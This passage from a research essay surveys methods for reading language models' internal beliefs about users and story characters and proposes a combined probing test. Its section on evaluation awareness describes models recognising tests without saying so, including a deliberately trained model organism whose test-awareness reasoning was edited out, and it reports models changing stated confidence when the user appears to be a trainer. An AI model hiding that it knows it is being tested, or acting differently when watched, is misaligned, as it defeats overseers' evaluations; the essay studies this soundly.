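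Researchers also changed the activations until the decoder's output changed, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. It usually did when the decoder read every layer. A decoder that read only one middle layer was about as accurate, but its output could change completely while the model's behaviour changed much less. So a change in the measurement of a model's belief doesn't by itself show that the belief has changed.

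A second test avoided this problem. Choi and colleagues used a separate method to find small groups of neurons that made the model treat a user as French, Indian or South Korean. When they adjusted these neurons, both decoders followed the change in behaviour fairly well, although nobody had trained them on such changes. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues later trained such systems to predict a model's behaviour directly.

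A smaller study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, found a wider gap between activations and statements. A probe detected the user's age group in Llama 3.2 3B's activations, but the model overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked about it. Steering the model towards the right age group improved its answers and how well it adapted to the user. A reader pointed out that the probe might have picked up the topic of the conversation instead, which could easily differ between children and older adults.

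### Where the labels come from

Choi and colleagues took their training labels from the model's behaviour. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, took them from its statements. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the users in some 58,000 conversations, covering 13 attributes such as income, emotional state and whether the user meant well. They recorded the probability of each option, then trained two small maps, *A* and *B*:

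v = A·h and h₂′ = h₂ + B·v.

Here *h* is the model's activation at the end of a conversation, and *v* compresses it to 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, with activation *h₂*, is prompted with only the multiple-choice question, so all its information about the user has to come through *v*. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until this copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

To test the result, Holmov and colleagues pushed activations from one value of an attribute towards another, for instance from "male" to "female". These are the shares of multiple-choice answers that changed:

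| Model | Learned vector | Ordinary activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The edits were only partly specific. In Llama, answers about the other twelve attributes changed 37% of the time on average.

The vector was trained with the model's reports as labels, so its agreement with those reports isn't evidence that they are accurate. If a model had learned never to call a user angry, the vector would reproduce that omission. The 78% has the same weakness, since it measures changes in the kind of answer the vector was trained to produce. The reports also changed somewhat when the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options. On average, only 72–78% of a model's answers agreed with its most common one.

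Effects on behaviour outside the training are better evidence. When Holmov and colleagues changed Llama's representation of a user's intentions, it refused requests less often, even though the requests were the same. Changing its representation of the user's gender had no more effect than a random edit. So researchers can start from self-reports and find a pattern the model uses, provided they check it against something other than self-reports.

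The study also found that probes trained on artificial examples, in which users announced an attribute ("I don't have much money"), scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar examples, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on ordinary conversations, where guessing would give 0.34. Steele and colleagues found much better transfer between stated and inferred beliefs in short stories, but a probe trained on "Anna believes the cup is blue" may still fail on a story that only implies her belief.

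Researchers can also train probes on labels taken from the facts. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play games in which they had to infer an opponent's strategy, a hidden card or a secret identity. Linear probes recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the models stated it in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, about a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

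A linear predictor given only the raw game information predicted an opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, nearly as well as the probe did. It stayed near chance on harder quantities, so the models had done some of the inference for those themselves.

This doesn't show that the models misreported their beliefs. A probe trained to predict the facts can use any information in the model that helps, including information the model doesn't treat as its own view. Suppose a model represents every clue that its opponent holds a high card but concludes that the card is low. The probe may use the clues to predict "high" correctly, while the model truthfully reports "low".

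| Source of labels | Used by | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Sobotka and colleagues | The probe finds clues that the model didn't turn into a view |
| The model's behaviour | Choi and colleagues | The choice of task biases the behaviour |
| The model's statements | Holmov and colleagues | The probe learns to repeat a misreport |

A false-belief story allows all three, because researchers know what Anna should believe and can record what the model does and what it states. Stories where these disagree are the most useful. For instance, if the model wrongly answers that Anna thinks the cup is red but the probe gives "blue", the probe may be detecting clues about what she saw rather than the model's view of her belief.

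### A model that doesn't mention it is being tested

If a model doesn't mention a belief, we can't tell whether it holds that belief. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether two Claude models recognised that they were being evaluated. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts might have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

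Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model for studying such silences. A *model organism* is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a property they want to investigate. They made theirs from Qwen3.5-27B in two stages:

1. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
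2. The model began adding the sign, but it also reasoned openly about whether it was being tested. So they had another model edit those passages out and trained the organism to prefer the edited versions.

The sign then served as a label for each response. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the organism added it to 99.7% of answers when told that it belonged to the fictional family. In 17.0% of cases, its reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question, compared with 34.5% for the original model.

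On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model's reasoning mentioned that somebody might be evaluating it in 14.0% of cases. The organism's reasoning did so in 0.5%, but the organism also added the sign to only 5.0% of its answers. So by default it seems to recognise exam-like questions rather than the purpose of a request. Telling the organism in the prompt that this was an evaluation raised its rate of adding the sign on HarmBench to 94.3%, and telling it that this wasn't one lowered the rate below 1% on every benchmark where the researchers tried it.

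They next tested whether internal tools could predict the sign before it appeared. One was the *Jacobian Lens*, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely. They measured each tool by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random response with the sign higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Tool | Versions tried | Best median AUC over four benchmarks |
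|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 10 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracles | 18 | 0.632 |

These are the best results from many versions and reading positions, so they are probably a little optimistic. On one benchmark, checking only whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" gave an AUC of 0.973, so the opening word is another surface feature that could be mistaken for a belief.

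The activations may still carry the belief in a form these tools missed. Donnelly and colleagues built the tools on the original model, and they may sometimes have measured the organism's activations before it recognised a test. The sign is also an imperfect label, because the model may have partly learned to attach it to exam formats. A yes-or-no label may be too simple. OpenAI notes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably or switch between stated beliefs about which one they are in.

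Evaluation awareness is a belief about the model's own situation. It is related to mental-state attribution, since a model that thinks somebody is testing it attributes an intention to that person. But a model can recognise an exam question from its format without considering anybody's mind. The experiment is relevant to Anna mainly because it shows that a tool must be tested on the particular belief being studied, even when it has worked elsewhere.

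### A combined test

The design proposed below would test whether one internal pattern encodes Anna's belief, which of the model's outputs depend on that pattern, and whether the model can report anything about it. None of the studies described here has carried out this design.

In one story, Anna goes into the garden while Ben repaints the blue cup red. The story has two versions, which differ only in whether Anna *can* or *cannot* see Ben from there. A third character, Carol, is away in both versions and always thinks the cup is blue. Other sets of stories use different colours, objects and ways of finding out about the change, with the usual controls for order and wording.

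**Four outputs.** After each story, the researchers collect four outputs in separate runs, so that no output can be based on another:

- **Answer:** What colour does Anna think the cup is?
- **Reason:** Which event in the story explains what Anna thinks about its colour?
- **Action:** Anna has to name the colour to earn a point for the model's team. The model can tell her for half a point or pass for free, as in Ackerman's game. It should tell her only if she missed the repainting.
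- **Introspective report:** Does your current view of what Anna thinks fit the story? Answer only "yes" or "no".

The model should reply without written reasoning at first. If it reasoned separately in each of the four runs, the outputs might disagree only because it had reached different conclusions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case and then give a probability. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which reasoning came before.

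The researchers use other stories to train a probe for Anna's belief, then apply it at the end of this story and again at the end of each question. In most language models, the activations at a word depend only on that word and earlier ones, so the questions cannot affect the first measurement, which is the same for all four runs. If the probe finds Anna's belief only after the question, the model probably worked it out when asked. If the probe finds the belief after the direct question but not after the request for an action, that would explain why a model can answer correctly and act wrongly.

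In the version where Anna missed the repainting, the researchers replace the activation pattern for her belief with one copied from another story. Copying is safer than adjusting activations until the probe changes, given what happened with Choi and colleagues' single-layer decoder. The researchers make the replacement at the end of the story in some runs and after the question in others, because the model might otherwise recover the original belief from the story.

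Two replacements give different predictions:

| Anna's belief changed from blue to | Answer | Reason | Action | Introspective report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | "Red" | She saw the repainting | Changes from telling to passing | Changes to "no" |
| Green | "Green" | Nothing in the story fits | Still tells her | Changes to "no" |

If the model also passes in the green version, the edit has probably disturbed its choice of action without changing its representation of Anna's belief. The edit should also leave answers about Carol and the cup's actual colour unchanged.

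Some outputs will change after any disturbance, so the researchers should subtract the share of outputs that change after random edits of the same size. They should decide in advance how large the remaining effect must be for an output to count as "moved".

Another model receives the same text and predicts whether the first model's view fits the story. It can't detect the edits, so if the researchers edit half the runs, it should be right about 50% of the time. If the first model is right in 65% of 200 runs, its advantage is 15 points, more than four times the standard error of about 3.5 points. That would be good evidence that it has privileged access to some fact about its own state. The first model should still report "yes" after random edits that don't change its answer. If it doesn't, it may only be detecting a disturbance.

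The report in this test is simpler than "I kept track of what Anna saw". A second question is closer to that kind of report, "Would your answer have been different if Anna had seen the repainting?" Researchers can check the reply because they have also run the version of the story in which she sees it. An outside model would usually predict "yes", so the informative stories are those where the first model gives the same answer to both versions, making "no" the correct reply.

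### What the outcomes would mean

Suppose the probe finds Anna's belief and the researchers change it to red. These are the main possible results:

| Answer | Reason | Action | Report | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves | The model uses one record of her belief widely and can report something about it |
| Moves | Moves | Moves | Stays | It uses the record but can't report the change |
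| Moves | Moves | Stays | Stays | The record affects what it says about Anna but not what it does |
| Moves | Stays | Moves | Stays | It uses the record, but the reason comes from the story or from stock explanations |
| Stays | Stays | Moves | Stays | It acts on the record, while its answer comes from somewhere else |
| Stays | Stays | Stays | Moves | It detects a disturbance but doesn't use the pattern to think about Anna |
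| Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | The model doesn't use the pattern, or the edit was too weak or in the wrong place |

If the edit also changes the answers about Carol or the cup's actual colour, it has changed more than Anna's belief, and none of these interpretations is reliable. The partial results for Llama's user model suggest that this could happen often.

The second row seems the most likely outcome for a capable open-weight model that acts on beliefs at all. Models often fail to detect much stronger and stranger changes to their activations, so they would probably miss a change to their representation of one character's belief. In that case, the model's answers and actions would be evidence about what it represents, and its introspective reports would add very little.

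Sobotka and colleagues' results fall between the third row and the last. When they steered models towards a different view of an opponent's strategy, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the card game, one model stayed near chance. The researchers also calculated that in about 95% of the matrix games, a player who chose the best move for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did, so the models had information good enough to play better but used it poorly. This calculation doesn't depend on having edited the right pattern.

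Results won't always fit a single row of the table. The edits might change the model's answer in 90% of runs and its action in 40%, and the model might use the record only for simple choices. The researchers should repeat the edits at several layers before concluding that they don't change an output.

### What outsiders can do with closed models

The most serious practical objection is that only their developers can run this test on most leading models. Sobotka and colleagues point out that the developers of closed models don't give users access to the activations. Results from open-weight models may not apply to larger systems with different training.

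Outside researchers can still run the behavioural half of the test by replacing "cannot" with "can" and checking which of the four outputs change. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used a similar method to study how models treat different users, changing only who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 22 of 24 models reported less confidence that they would act as they had said than they did with ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant for 16 of them.

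In their main experiment, the reasoning of two Claude models mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. The researchers saw only summaries of this reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that all 15 models tested acknowledged a user's preferences less often when the prompt implied them than when it stated them. Some stories about Anna should therefore leave the model to infer what she could see.

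Smolin and Wilder offer a way to test whether different outputs depend on a common belief. In one of their tasks, a model reads part of a game of Werewolf and considers whether a certain player is secretly the werewolf. Across 16 prompts, it gives a probability, says whether it would vote the player out, and accepts or refuses various bets. Smolin and Wilder then assume that a single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all the replies. For a yes-or-no decision,

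log[P(yes) ÷ (1 − P(yes))] = α + β × log[z ÷ (1 − z)].

The constants α and β describe how readily the model says "yes" to that prompt and how strongly its choice depends on *z*. If the model's belief is 25%, it should vote the player out when told to act on anything above 20%, but not when the threshold is 33%. The researchers estimate *z* from some replies and test whether it predicts the others.

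The predictions matched the replies well for the most capable models, which included closed GPT-5.6 models. Given two cases with different replies, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. This is encouraging for self-reports, at least when the model reports a probability rather than a process.

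In the cup story, *z* would be the model's confidence that Anna thinks the cup is red. If one value of *z* predicted what the model said about her, whether it told her the colour, and which bets it accepted, a collection of unrelated rules would be a less plausible explanation. The last-in-the-room rule would give equally consistent replies, so matched stories are still needed to rule it out.

Open-weight models can help interpret these behavioural results. Researchers could run the full test on many of them to find out which patterns of behaviour accompany a working internal record. If every open model that passed the behavioural half also had such a record, a closed model's pass would be stronger evidence that it has one too, though its developer might have trained it in ways that let it pass without one.

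A developer could also run the internal measurements itself, using stories that outside researchers write and keep secret until the test. The researchers would fix the predictions and controls in advance, and the developer would return the probe scores and the effects of each edit without releasing the weights. The researchers would have to trust that the developer had run the test as agreed, but they could include stories in which Anna's belief doesn't change and check that the developer reports no effect for them.
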